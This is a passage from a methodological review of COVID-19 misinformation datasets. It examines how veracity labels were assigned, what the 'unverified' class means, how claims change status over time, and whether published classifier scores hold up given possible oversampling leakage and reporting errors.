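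For CoAID, Cui and Lee counted any article from the nine trusted outlets as true, so the true articles needed no annotators. They took their short claims from the World Health Organization and the website Medical News Today. In describing how they built the dataset, they report no second round of labelling and no agreement figure.

| Dataset | Basis of the labels | Reported agreement | Approximate kappa |
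|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset | Fact-checkers' verdicts, web search, common sense | None for veracity | – |
| ArCOV19-Rumors | Verdict on the claim, then stance of the tweet | 87% on relevance, 80% on stance | 0.58–0.63 for stance |
| Janssens and colleagues | Two annotators using BBC News and Reuters | None | – |
| infodemic 2019 | Original verdicts with later changes, plus official advice | 91% questionable, 92% false, 97% true | 0.90 |
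| CoAID | Trusted outlets for true articles, fact-checkers for false ones | None | – |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the datasets by label quality. The stance figure for ArCOV19-Rumors measures agreement between two people reading the same tweets, while the figures for "infodemic 2019" measure agreement between the finished labels and a majority opinion. None of them measures how often the original fact-checkers were right.

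### When the verdict covers more than the sentence

A fact-checker often examines a whole post, including its pictures and the story around it. If a dataset keeps only one sentence from the post, the verdict may be wrong for that sentence. Thibault and colleagues found an example in LIAR-New, a collection of statements that PolitiFact had checked. PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it accompanied a fake video, but the statement did not mention the video and would be true by itself.

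The same could happen with the false story in ArCOV19-Rumors that grew out of a 2016 video of China's president visiting a mosque. The full claim is correctly labelled false because it says the president asked for prayers against the pandemic. If it were shortened to "China's president visits a mosque", it would still be labelled false but would no longer include the part that made it false.

The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset is open to this error because it pairs single sentences and tweets with verdicts copied directly from fact-checking sites. A classifier that correctly labels an affected sentence as written would be marked wrong for disagreeing with the dataset. Researchers can find these cases only by comparing the stored sentence with the original fact-check.

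### Labels that follow the source

Labelling articles by source is much faster than checking each one. *ReCOVery* (2020) contains 2,029 news articles about the coronavirus and 140,820 tweets that spread them. Each article is given the credibility rating of its outlet. Luo and colleagues put the split at 1,364 reliable and 665 unreliable articles, based on outlet ratings from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. *ReCOVery* acknowledges that this approach trades some accuracy for scale.

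Thibault and colleagues note in the method's defence that experts tend to give news outlets similar ratings. But they also point out that people tend to distrust good sources they don't know, and that accuracy varies within an outlet. An outlet's rating is therefore better evidence about its articles as a group than about any one of them. The rating is misleading when a careful newspaper publishes a mistaken report or an unreliable site gives the correct date of a lockdown.

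Solovev and Pröllochs add that source-based labels miss false rumours from influential individuals and new websites. This is a serious gap for social media research, because many rumours there start with a person rather than a news outlet.

*Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* proposes using source ratings as "weak labels", which are easy to obtain but may contain errors. A model then refines these labels, because a source's rating can be wrong for an individual article or post.

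"Infodemic 2019" has a version of the same problem, because in its raw data a record's origin in Weibo is enough to predict its label. Luo and colleagues labelled every record from Weibo's community management centre as false. Ordinary users report suspicious posts to this centre, and a committee of reputable users rules on them. Records from the Jiaozhen app could be true, false or questionable. Its staff work with doctors, professors, the police and news media before publishing these verdicts.

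Source-based labels also let a classifier raise its score by recognising an outlet's style, even if it cannot judge claims. In CoAID, for example, all the true articles come from health and science sites.

### Which claims fact-checkers choose

Because professional checking is slow and expensive, fact-checkers examine only some claims, and their choices can bias a dataset towards certain topics or verdicts. FakeCovid is an extreme example, with 7,623 news claims about COVID-19 from 92 fact-checking sites. After Thibault and colleagues converted its verdicts to a common scheme, 94% of the claims were labelled false and less than 1% true. In ClaimsKG, a general collection from 13 fact-checking sites, 63% were labelled false and 17% true.

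These proportions describe what fact-checkers publish and don't measure how much of the information in circulation was false. In the copy of the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset that Thibault and colleagues used, 26% of claims are true, a much larger share than in FakeCovid. Some of these true claims may be routine news updates that no fact-checker would have thought worth investigating. If so, a classifier could separate many true claims from false ones by distinguishing routine news from stories that fact-checkers would investigate.

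The way tweets are collected can also affect which rumours a dataset includes. Solovev and Pröllochs included a tweet only if someone had replied with a link to a fact-check. A false rumour that nobody challenged in this way would not appear in their data, however many people had shared it. Of the tweets they collected, 35% were true and 47% false.

### How closely fact-checkers agree

Despite these problems, there is good evidence that professional fact-checkers' verdicts are consistent with one another. Solovev and Pröllochs cite a 2018 study by Vosoughi and colleagues, which found that pairs of fact-checking sites agreed on 95–98% of the rumours they both examined. The sites agreed on all the rumours they had classified as true or false. This supports copying the verdict when a site gives a clear "true" or "false". It also suggests that Cheng and colleagues' voting rule rarely changed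 a label.

The study predates the pandemic, when the evidence on some health claims changed within months. Two sites could publish different verdicts on such a claim and both be right, because they checked it at different times. Haouari and colleagues removed such claims, but Cheng and colleagues do not describe doing so.

High agreement between fact-checkers also doesn't show whether the labels that the dataset's builders themselves assigned are accurate. To assess those labels, someone would need to have professional fact-checkers judge a random sample of the social-media claims without seeing the labels, and then compare the two sets of judgements.

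## What the unverified label means and how studies treat it

In the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, 1,554 of the 6,834 claims are labelled "unverified". Cheng and colleagues define the label in two slightly different ways. In their table of labels, it means a claim that is hard to judge "at the time of labeling", while in their account of the news claims, it means one that nobody could verify "by the time of the collection". Neither definition specifies why a claim is hard to judge or verify, which can happen for at least four reasons.

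### Four reasons for one label

Some unverified claims are ones that nobody has checked. The dataset's rule for claims found only on social media produces such cases. For example, if someone tweeted that a local pharmacy had run out of masks, a phone call might have settled it, but the label shows only that the labellers' web search found nothing.

Sometimes the evidence needed to verify a claim does not exist yet. *Misinformation Has High Perplexity* (2020) presents a test set of 142 scientific and medical claims about COVID-19, some of which could not be settled from the findings of the time, including a prediction about when the coronavirus would die off.

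Experts can also disagree, or the evidence can be mixed. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in hospitalised COVID-19 patients. *Disinformation in the Online Information Ecosystem* (2020) recounts that the agency then revoked the authorisation because the risks appeared to outweigh the benefits. A labeller working between those decisions could have found reputable sources for either view. Climate-Fever, a dataset of climate change claims, has a separate "disputed" label for such cases, but the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset does not.

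Finally, the text may be too vague to check. Thibault and colleagues give the example of a claim that COVID-19 cases were rising because testing was rising. The claim names no place or date, so it could be true of one country in April and false of another in July. LIAR-New has a label for whether a statement has enough context, separate from the label for its verdict.

Whether an unverified label can be updated depends on why the claim is unverified. More work would settle many unchecked claims, and time may settle those that lack evidence or divide experts, but neither helps with a claim that doesn't specify what it is about.

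Combining datasets gives the label further meanings. Thibault and colleagues use "unknown" for claims that are unproven, unrelated to the topic or lacking any information about their veracity. In one collection of 155,468 tweets about fake cures and 5G, 98% are "unknown" under this scheme, mainly because the original researchers annotated only 4,800 of them. Fact-checkers' wording also complicates the label. *Natural Language Inference with Self-Attention for Veracity Assessment of Pandemic Claims* groups the verdict "Unproven" with "Not true" and "Conspiracy theory", but keeps "No evidence" separate.

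### One claim at three dates

Under the definition that Zubiaga and colleagues adopted, every rumour is unverified when someone posts it. If labels described what was known at posting, all genuine rumours would therefore have the same label. The labels "true" and "false" always come from a later check, and "unverified" applies to the rumours that this check leaves unresolved. Researchers test programs at a third date, perhaps years after the labelling.

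The status of one claim in MM-COVID, a collection of COVID-19 claims in six languages, changed over time. The claim was that the label on Lysol, a disinfectant, states that the product was tested against the new coronavirus.

Similar claims were circulating by the end of January 2020, when Facebook users noticed "Human Coronavirus" on Lysol's packaging and concluded that the virus wasn't new. O'Rourke (2020), in *No, a Lysol label doesn’t prove the coronavirus isn’t new*, rated one such post false for PolitiFact on 5 February. The packaging referred to an older coronavirus that causes the common cold. Lysol claimed only that some of its products worked against viruses "similar to" the new one. The claim in MM-COVID was false at that point.

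The label in MM-COVID is also "false". Thibault and colleagues trace it to a verdict that the news agency AFP published in September 2020, when, they write, no Lysol product had yet been tested against the virus. However, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced on 6 July 2020 that it had approved two Lysol products on the basis of laboratory tests against the virus, and that it had approved label claims to that effect. AFP's verdict was therefore either published before September or out of date when it appeared, unless it concerned a photograph of an old label.

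Thibault and colleagues later gave the claim to GPT-4, a language model, with access to web search. It returned "true" because a Lysol product had by then passed such tests. The answer was scored as an error, although it was correct when it was given.

A true claim can also become false over time. In April 2022, PolitiFact gave a "mostly true" rating to a statement that US inflation had risen in every month of Joe Biden's presidency. The same system, using data from January 2024, labelled the statement false.

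The facts themselves changed in the inflation example, but "Lysol kills the new coronavirus" was presumably as true in February 2020 as in July. In February, nobody had the tests to show it. Lead Stories' *Lysol Products Can Kill Older Strains Of Coronavirus* (2020) rated the claim "partly false" because of the missing tests, although "unverified" would have been more accurate. A change from "unverified" to "true" usually reflects new knowledge, while a change from "false" to "true" can mean that the world has changed or that the first verdict was a mistake.

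The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset probably contains claims with the same problem. Cheng and colleagues compared how often certain words, including "chloroquine", appeared in false and other claims, and most of their material dates from the first three months of 2020, before the drug lost its authorisation. They do not mention repeating their web searches when they revised the labels, so a claim that was unresolved in March 2020 could still be labelled "unverified" when the paper came out in May 2021.

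### Keeping, dropping or merging the class

With a three-label dataset, researchers can keep all three labels, drop the unverified claims, or merge them with one of the other classes. *Evaluating BERT-based Pre-training Language Models for Detecting Misinformation* (Anggrainingsih, Hassan and Datta, 2022) excludes the unverified rumours in PHEME as beyond the scope of the study. This removed 697 of 2,402 rumours and left 1,067 true and 638 false. A program that labels every rumour true would be right for 44% of the full set and 63% of the reduced one.

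Cheng and colleagues kept the three labels but used a merged class, "non-false", to analyse vocabulary. For each word, they calculated the share of its occurrences in claims that came from false claims. This share was about 0.5 for the most frequent distinctive words in both ordinary COVID-19 tweets and non-false claims, and they concluded that tweets about COVID-19 lean towards non-false.

The evidence for this is weak because 52% of the claims in the dataset are false, so any word unrelated to veracity would have a rate of about 0.5. "Non-false" also does not mean "true", because 48% of the claims in the merged class are unverified.

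*Misinformation Has High Perplexity*, by contrast, labelled myths that nobody could yet verify as "false", so the same unverified claim could count as false in one study and non-false in another.

For the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, the choice has these effects:

| Treatment of unverified claims | Resulting classes | Accuracy of always answering "false" | Macro F1 of the same answer | Macro F1 of random guessing in proportion |
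|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 1,699 true, 3,581 false, 1,554 unverified | 52.4% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Drop | 1,699 true, 3,581 false | 67.8% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Merge with true | 3,253 non-false, 3,581 false | 52.4% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Merge with false | 1,699 true, 5,135 not true | 75.1% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

In the last row, "false" stands for the merged class "not true".

Merging classes raises scores even if a program's answers stay the same, because mistakes between the merged classes no longer count. The imaginary program from the earlier worked example, which labels half of each class correctly, has an accuracy of 50% on the three classes. Its accuracy rises to 62% if "unverified" is merged with "true" in both the dataset and the program's answers, and to 69% if "unverified" is merged with "false" instead.

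How a study treats the "unverified" label also changes what the program has to predict. If the study merges "unverified" into "true", the program has to predict whether anyone has shown a claim to be wrong, which might suit a platform that removes only proven falsehoods. Merging it into "false" means predicting whether anyone has confirmed the claim, a reasonable test for medical advice. Dropping the class limits the test to claims that someone has already settled. A program in use can't be limited this way, because nobody knows in advance which new claims will be settled.

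### Sixteen Danish rumours

In an early study, *Danish Stance Classification and Rumour Resolution*, Lillie and Middelboe (2019) compared several ways of treating the unverified label on the same data. They collected 16 rumours from the discussion site Reddit, of which three were true, three false and ten unverified. Their classifier uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, to learn how support, denials, queries and comments typically follow one another in discussions of true and false rumours. It ignores the wording of the rumour, but one version also uses the times of the posts.

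They treated the unverified rumours as false, then as true, and then as a third class. The table gives the highest accuracy for each treatment, converted here into numbers of rumours, when they trained on PHEME and tested on the Danish rumours.

| Treatment | Classes | Best result | Always choosing the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified as false | 13 false, 3 true | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
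| Unverified as true | 13 true, 3 false | 13 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Three classes | 10 unverified, 3 true, 3 false | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |

Lillie and Middelboe favour treating unverified rumours as false, and suggest that people may react to both in much the same way. But their best result, 14 correct answers out of 16, is only one rumour better than that of a program that ignores its input. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from roughly 64% to 97%, and they selected this result from several, having tried different models and different ways of dividing the discussions. They caution that so small a sample may not be representative.

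They also split the discussions into 596 branches, each a chain of replies, and trained and tested on the Danish data alone. Treating unverified rumours as false again gave the best macro F1, at 0.68, compared with 0.62 for treating them as true and 0.53 for keeping three classes. A macro F1 of 0.68 is well above guessing, but a program could match the 83% accuracy by always answering "false". The 596 branches come from only 16 rumours, and branches of the same discussion share posts. Unless all the branches of a rumour are in either the training set or the test set, leakage can inflate the scores. A convincing comparison would need hundreds of separate rumours, with enough true and false ones to show which the unverified ones resemble.

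The thesis also includes a rumour whose status changed. A Reddit discussion concerned a possible wolf attack on sheep, which the linked news article could not confirm. The researchers' demonstration program classified the rumour as "true", and DNA tests later showed that wolves were responsible. But the researchers had trained the program to treat unverified rumours as false, so its prediction would have been scored as wrong at the time, even though it later proved correct.

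### Should a dataset have an unverified label?

The best reason to keep the unverified label is that it lets a program leave a claim undecided. In February 2020, a program with only two labels would have had to mark "Lysol kills the new coronavirus" as true without evidence, or as false, though tests later supported it. Zubiaga and colleagues point out that identifying doubtful posts early is useful in itself, because a system can warn readers that the information may turn out to be false.

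A two-class program could also return no label when it assigns neither one a high probability. But if it uses only the text, that probability depends on how closely a claim resembles the training examples. A false claim in familiar wording could therefore get a confident label even when no evidence was available.

The objection to the "unverified" label is that it often reflects how hard the annotators looked rather than anything about the claim. Suppose two tweets report mask shortages at two hospitals in almost the same words. A newspaper investigates and confirms only one report, so that tweet is labelled "true" and the other "unverified". A text classifier cannot tell them apart. At best, it can learn which kinds of claims tend to be fact-checked, and more persistent annotators would have given it different labels to learn from.

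This objection is strong for programs that read only the claim, and most researchers have used the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset with such programs. It is weaker for programs that search for evidence up to a fixed date, because "unverified" can be the correct answer on that date. The label then tests whether a program can detect a lack of evidence, but only if the dataset gives the date and separates claims that nobody had checked from claims that nobody could have settled.

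### What a dated label would record

Thibault and colleagues found that many claim datasets give neither the date of the claim nor the date of the fact-check. The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset has publication dates for many records, but Cheng and colleagues list no field for the date of the verdict. To make a label interpretable years later, a record would need:

- the full claim, with the date and place of posting
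- the verdict, the date of the decision and the date to which the verdict applies
- the evidence consulted, or the searches that found none
- the method, such as a copied fact-check or the annotator's own judgement
- for an unverified claim, which of the four reasons applies
- any earlier verdicts, with the date and reason for each change

Two claims about Lysol show how such a history would look:

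| Claim | Verdict for early February 2020 | Verdict for 6 July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A Lysol product has passed tests against the new coronavirus | False: the maker cited only similar viruses | True: the EPA had approved two products after laboratory tests |
| Lysol kills the new coronavirus on surfaces | Unverified: no test results yet | True for the two approved products |

Some fact-checkers already keep part of this history. Full Fact's *Dettol hasn’t tested its products against the new Wuhan coronavirus yet* (2020) dates its verdict 17 February, and the site later added a note that disinfectants such as Dettol may kill the virus on surfaces. A dataset that copies only the verdict loses the date and the note.

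The dataset as a whole also needs a version number. Cheng and colleagues promised to keep revising their labels, and the copy that Thibault and colleagues analysed has 7,179 records. Its percentages correspond to about 1,878 true, 3,681 false and 1,620 unverified claims, which is 179, 100 and 66 more than in the original 6,834. These totals do not show whether any of the original unverified claims were later resolved, so a researcher would have to compare the two files claim by claim to find out.

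## What classifiers scored and whether the scores can be reproduced

Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset and reported a macro F1 of 85.98 ± 0.10% for sorting claims into true, false and unverified. A study published in 2026 repeated the task with a similar language model and reached about 71%. The original paper leaves out details that could explain the gap, most importantly whether the researchers tested the classifier partly on artificial claims made from its training examples.

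### The original classifier

The classifier uses only the text of a claim. Cheng and colleagues built it in four stages:

1. The pretrained language model BERT turns the words of the claim into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, meaning that they continued its training for their own purpose.
2. A variational autoencoder compresses these vectors. It consists of an encoder, which reduces each input to a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the input from that list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the short list has to keep the main features of the text. The researchers took this stage from VRoC, a rumour classifier that three of them had published in 2020.
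3. ADASYN, an oversampling method, adds artificial examples of the smaller classes until the classes are about equal in size.
4. A neural network with four layers takes the compressed features and chooses a label.

The system was evaluated with five-fold cross-validation. The same design scored 70.25 ± 0.02% on the stance of replies and 77.32 ± 0.16% on sentiment.

The fine-tuning in the first stage could already cause leakage. If the researchers fine-tuned BERT on the veracity labels of all 6,834 claims before dividing the data into folds, the vectors for the test claims would contain information about their labels. The paper does not specify which claims or labels they used for fine-tuning.

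The paper also does not specify whether ADASYN was applied before or after the data was split, and the order in which it describes the steps does not establish this. It describes the balancing before the final network and mentions cross-validation last, which would fit balancing the whole dataset before splitting it, but papers often describe the parts of a system before the test.

### How oversampling can leak

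ADASYN works on vectors, so its artificial claims are points in space that nobody can read as sentences. To make one, it takes a real claim *x* from a small class, picks another claim *x′* of the same class from among its nearest neighbours, and places a new point somewhere on the line between them:

$$s = x + \lambda\,(x' - x),\qquad \lambda \text{ random between 0 and 1}$$

The new point gets the same label as the two points it was made from. ADASYN makes more points around claims whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes, because those claims are the hardest to classify.

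The dataset has 3,581 false, 1,699 true and 1,554 unverified claims. To balance the three classes, ADASYN has to add about 1,882 true and 2,027 unverified points. The balanced data has 10,743 items, of which 3,909 (36%) are synthetic.

Suppose the researchers balanced the data first and then divided it at random into five folds. Each parent of a synthetic test item has a one-in-five chance of being in the same test fold and a four-in-five chance of being in the training data. The possible cases are:

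| Parents of a synthetic test item | Share of synthetic test items |
|---|---|
| Both in the training data | 64% |
| One in the training data | 32% |
| Neither in the training data | 4% |

So 96% of the synthetic test items would have at least one parent in the training set. Many would lie very close to that parent, because half of the random values of λ put the new point within a quarter of the line's length from one end. A classifier could label such a point correctly by memorising the parent.

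Information about the real test claims would also leak into the training data. Each unverified claim would help generate 2.6 synthetic points on average, and about two of these would be in the training data with the correct label. Each true claim would help generate 1.8 synthetic points on average.

Synthetic examples would distort the results for the two classes that are hardest to classify correctly. They would make up 53% of the "true" test items and 57% of the "unverified" ones, but none of the "false" ones. Macro F1 gives the three classes equal weight, so two-thirds of the score would depend on classes that are mostly synthetic.

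The safe order is to split the data first and balance only the training part. Each round would start with about 5,467 training claims, and ADASYN would add roughly 3,130 synthetic ones. The 1,367 test claims would all be real and keep their natural proportions. If Cheng and colleagues did this, their score has no leakage from oversampling.

### What "± 0.10" could mean

The paper doesn't define the figure after the ± sign, and it is surprisingly small. Even a perfectly stable classifier scores differently from fold to fold, because some folds happen to contain easier claims. For a score of about 86% on 1,367 claims, the standard deviation from this alone is roughly

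$$\sqrt{\frac{0.86\times 0.14}{1367}}\approx 0.0094$$

or 0.9 percentage points, nine times the reported figure. This is the formula for accuracy. Macro F1 usually varies somewhat more, since it depends heavily on the smaller classes.

If ± 0.10 is the standard deviation of the scores from the five folds, chance would produce such close agreement only about once in 4,000 attempts. If it is the standard error of their average, the expected value is about 0.4 points, and chance would produce a value as low as 0.10 about once in 170 attempts. Balancing the data before the split would enlarge each test fold to 2,149 items, but would only reduce the expected variation between folds to about 0.75 points.

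An innocent explanation is that the researchers may have repeated the whole five-fold procedure several times on the same folds and reported how much the averages differed. That would measure only the effect of random choices during training, such as the network's starting values, so 0.10 points would be quite believable. It would also explain the ± 0.02 for stance, even though sampling alone should move a fold's score by about 0.4 points if they used all 67,597 reactions.

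On this reading, the ± does not indicate how well the classifier would do on new claims, even claims of the same kind, so a reader who takes it as a margin of error will greatly overestimate the score's precision.

### The 2026 rerun

Rawa and Sienkiewicz (2026), in *Quantifying correlations between information overload and fake news during COVID-19 pandemic*, trained a classifier on the dataset so that they could estimate the share of false posts on Reddit. They write that the original veracity results "have been reproduced". Their own figures are much lower:

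| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 | Test claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 737 |
| Unverified | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 324 |
| True | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 375 |

The three F1 scores average 0.71, almost 15 points below the original. The classifier was right on 1,091 of the 1,436 claims, an accuracy of 76%. The difference from the original is about ten times what chance in the selection of test claims would produce, so "reproduced" can only mean repeating the task or finding the same broad pattern.

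Their method differed from the original. Their system, FakeBERT, also starts with BERT but passes its output through convolutional layers, which detect short patterns of neighbouring words. They trained these upper layers for ten passes through the data, then the whole network for five more. They mention no variational autoencoder or oversampling. The original design could therefore be better, although 15 points would be a remarkable gain from using different layers on top of the same language model.

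A calculation with the 2026 figures shows that leakage through oversampling could account for most of the gap. Adding 362 synthetic true claims and 413 synthetic unverified claims to the 1,436 test claims brings each class to 737. The calculation assumes that the classifier labels every synthetic claim correctly, since almost all of them have a parent claim in the training data, and that its answers on the real claims do not change.

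| | F1 false | F1 true | F1 unverified | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real claims only | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| With synthetic claims, all labelled correctly | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Macro F1 rises by 13 points, although the classifier does no better on any real claim. A figure of 0.86 is therefore about what one would expect from an ordinary BERT classifier tested on data balanced before the split, though this doesn't prove that the original score came about that way. Until someone runs the original code both with balancing before the split and with balancing after it, 0.71 is the safer estimate of what a text classifier can do on this dataset.

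In the rerun, the classifier correctly identified 90% of the false claims but only about 60% of the true and unverified ones. Rawa and Sienkiewicz accept this because the false class matters most for their purpose. But the classifier also labelled 112 of the 699 true or unverified claims "false", and on a platform where false posts are rare, such errors could outnumber the correct detections.

### One paper with accuracies of 75% and 99%

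In *A Natural Language Processing (NLP) Evaluation on COVID-19 Rumour Dataset* (2022), Fatima, Shaikh and colleagues enlarged the dataset with material from Google and ran two experiments on about 9,200 records. The two veracity results are too far apart for both to describe performance on unseen claims.

The first experiment compared two kinds of neural network. A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reads a text word by word and carries information forward. A temporal convolutional network, or TCN, applies filters to stretches of the text. The researchers tested both on 920 records:

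| Network | Accuracy | F1 false | F1 true | F1 unverified | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 73% | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| TCN | 75% | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

Both networks did better than a program that always answered "true", which would have been right on 49.6% of these records. They did badly on unverified claims, which made up only 13% of the test set.

Fatima and colleagues prefer the TCN, but it classified only 20 more of the 920 test records correctly than the LSTM, and that lead depends on when training stopped. The LSTM's accuracy reached 78.4% after four passes through the training data and fell to 73.3% after ten, while the TCN's started at 77.2% and ended at 75.4%. Over the ten passes, the error measure on the test records more than doubled for the LSTM and almost quadrupled for the TCN, as both networks memorised their training examples.

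The second experiment tested five models on veracity. For each model, the paper reports two accuracies and two losses, where a loss is the error measure that training is meant to reduce.

| Model | Accuracy | Validation accuracy | Loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 99.97% | 66.66% | 0.0309 | 0.3009 |
| LSTM with pretrained word vectors | 99.03% | 94.02% | 0.0211 | 0.0211 |
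| Bidirectional network with pretrained word vectors | 99.97% | 98.93% | 0.00928 | 0.00928 |
| LSTM with convolutional layer | 98.96% | 78.93% | 0.00928 | 0.00928 |
| BERT | 97.11% | 99.01% | 0.1226 | 0.0210 |

The researchers quote the first column and write that every model except BERT exceeded 99%, which is slightly wrong for the LSTM with a convolutional layer. Yet they conclude that BERT performed best, which fits the second column, where it scored highest, but not the first, where it scored lowest.

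The first column most likely shows accuracy on the training data. Keras, the software they name for the first experiment, labels accuracy on the training examples "accuracy" and accuracy on the held-back examples "val_accuracy". If so, the simple recurrent network's 99.97% and 66.66% would be an ordinary case of overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples.

The validation accuracies of 94% to 99% for the other three models still need explaining. Better models could explain part of the rise. The LSTM in the second experiment used word vectors pretrained on a large body of text, which usually help when there are few examples. But to raise accuracy from 73% to 94%, the vectors would have had to remove more than three-quarters of the errors. Leakage is a better candidate, for instance if the validation records were also in the training data. Duplicates in the enlarged dataset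 are a less convincing explanation, because they should have raised the scores in the first experiment too.

Some of the numbers are probably copying errors. The bidirectional network and the LSTM with a convolutional layer have identical losses on all three tasks, and their validation accuracies differ only in the first digit: 98.93% and 78.93% on veracity, 83.89% and 73.89% on stance, and 93.08% and 63.08% on sentiment. Separate training runs would almost never produce such matches.

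The first experiment has a similar slip. Its stance results list 2,462 test replies labelled "deny", but the paper counts only 1,750 such replies in the whole dataset. Swapping the "deny" and "comment" rows would make the class sizes fit. The copy of the paper in PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical research, has no correction or retraction notice.

The first experiment is therefore the only usable one. It reports results for each class and the number of test records, and its scores are consistent with the 2026 rerun. The 99% score is not good evidence that programs can recognise false claims about COVID-19.

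### Scores on the news claims alone

Warman and Kabir (2023), in *COVIDFakeExplainer*, built a browser extension that labels text the user selects as real or fake. To choose a model for it, they tested several on the news half of the dataset, leaving out the unverified claims. This left 659 true claims and 3,040 false claims. BERT classified 94.59% of the test claims correctly, while a bidirectional LSTM and a simple convolutional network each classified 88.38% correctly.

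These scores are much higher than 76%, but the task is easier. The test set had 308 false claims and 62 true ones, so a program that always answered "false" would have been right 83.2% of the time. BERT made 20 errors, compared with 62 for that program.

Warman and Kabir's F1 of 94.75% is weighted by class size rather than macro-averaged, so false claims count about five times as much as true ones. The published figures fit one set of results, in which BERT found 57 of the 62 true claims and wrongly labelled 15 of the 308 false claims "true". These counts give an F1 of 0.85 for true claims and 0.97 for false ones, and a macro F1 of 0.91. Warman and Kabir report that the model misclassified 20.83% of the real news, but that percentage matches the share of claims labelled "true" that were false (15 of 72). BERT missed only 8% of the true claims.

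They also repeated the test after increasing the number of true claims in both the training and test sets to match the number of false ones. BERT's accuracy fell to 75.97%. A classifier with the earlier error rates would still get 93.5% right on a balanced test set, so something about the training or the added examples must have made the task harder.

The change is described only as augmentation or oversampling. If true claims were copied, each one appeared about five times in every pass through the training data, and BERT may have memorised them instead of learning what they had in common. Copies in both the training and test data would have raised the score, so this test probably didn't have that form of leakage. The result suggests that oversampling can lower a classifier's score when copies don't leak into the test data.

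BERT trained on CoAID was only 55% accurate on these news claims, but BERT trained on these news claims was 99% accurate on CoAID.

The counts also make it possible to estimate how much the two halves of the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset differ. If the 430 news claims that Warman and Kabir left out are the unverified ones, subtracting their figures from the totals gives the make-up of the tweets:

| | True | False | Unverified |
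|---|---|---|---|
| News claims | 659 (16%) | 3,040 (74%) | 430 (10%) |
| Tweets | 1,040 (38%) | 541 (20%) | 1,124 (42%) |

A program could rely on this difference instead of the meaning of a claim. Labelling every news claim "false" and every tweet "unverified" would give 60.9% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.44 on the whole dataset, compared with 52.4% and 0.23 for labelling everything "false". Tweets are easy to recognise from hashtags, links and user names, so part of any score on the combined data may come from telling the two sources apart. Researchers can check this by scoring each source separately.

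The table brings together the main in-dataset results. An asterisk marks figures calculated from the published results.

| Study and model | Data | Classes | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Accuracy of always choosing the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, BERT with autoencoder | Whole dataset | 3 | – | 0.86 | 52.4%* |
| Rawa and Sienkiewicz, FakeBERT | Whole dataset, larger version | 3 | 76.0%* | 0.71* | 51.3%* |
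| Fatima and colleagues, TCN | Dataset with added records | 3 | 75% | 0.68 | 49.6%* |
| Warman and Kabir, BERT | News half without unverified claims | 2 | 94.6% | 0.91* | 83.2%* |

### How many claims the dataset has

Studies that name the same dataset give different numbers of records, and some of the differences affect the scores.

| Source | Total | True | False | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
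| Cheng and colleagues | 6,834 | 1,699 | 3,581 | 1,554 |
| *Fine-Tuning BERT Models to Classify Misinformation on Garlic and COVID-19 on Twitter* | 5,280 | 1,699 | 3,581 | Dropped |
| Warman and Kabir | 3,699 | 659 | 3,040 | Dropped |
| Thibault and colleagues | 7,179 | about 1,878 | about 3,681 | about 1,620 |
| Fatima and colleagues | 9,199 | 4,485 | 3,460 | 1,254 |

The studies in the second and third rows used only part of the data, which explains their figures. According to the garlic study, its researchers accessed the files on 19 February 2022, so the true and false counts in the first two rows come from a copy about nine months newer than the original paper.

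The version with 7,179 records has 345 more than the paper describes. Rawa and Sienkiewicz must have used it too, although they give the size as 6,834, because their test fold has 1,436 claims. That is a fifth of 7,179, whereas a fifth of 6,834 is 1,367. The class proportions in their fold are also within a tenth of a percentage point of those that Thibault and colleagues list.

The extra records could be new claims or duplicates. If each were a second copy of a different claim, about 8% of the test claims in a random five-fold split would have an identical copy in the training data. A classifier that was otherwise right 76% of the time would gain nearly two percentage points by memorising those copies. That gain is too small to change the conclusions about the 2026 rerun, but it is about as large as the difference between the two networks that Fatima and colleagues compared.

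The enlarged dataset of Fatima and colleagues has 121 fewer false claims and 300 fewer unverified ones than the original, so they can't simply have added to its 6,834 records. They may have started from the 4,129 news claims. If so, 5,070 of their records were new, including 85% of the true ones, and a classifier could find most of the true claims by recognising the style of the new text.

The paper explains that the sentiment classes guided the collection of more material, but not how new records were judged true or false. Its data statement links only to the original repository. Without the added records, nobody can rerun either experiment or check the new labels.

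Cheng and colleagues made their own data much easier to obtain. Their paper links to a GitHub repository with the full dataset and the crawler code. It does not mention classifier code or a list of the claims in each fold, and it does not give the learning rate or number of training passes. Another researcher can therefore build a similar classifier but can't tell whether a difference in score comes from the data, the split or the settings.

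Haouari and colleagues released ArCOV19-Rumors with their annotation guidelines and the tweet identifiers for each fold used in their own tests. Publishing the split this way takes little effort, and it lets anyone who has the tweets train a new classifier on the same examples and compare the scores directly.

### Lost tweets and paid access

Some datasets, such as *CMU-MisCOV19*, contain tweet identifiers instead of text. To get the text, a user has to send each identifier to the platform's application programming interface (API), a service that lets programs request data. The API returns the tweet only if it is still public, so the text is no longer available if the author has deleted the tweet or the platform has suspended the account.

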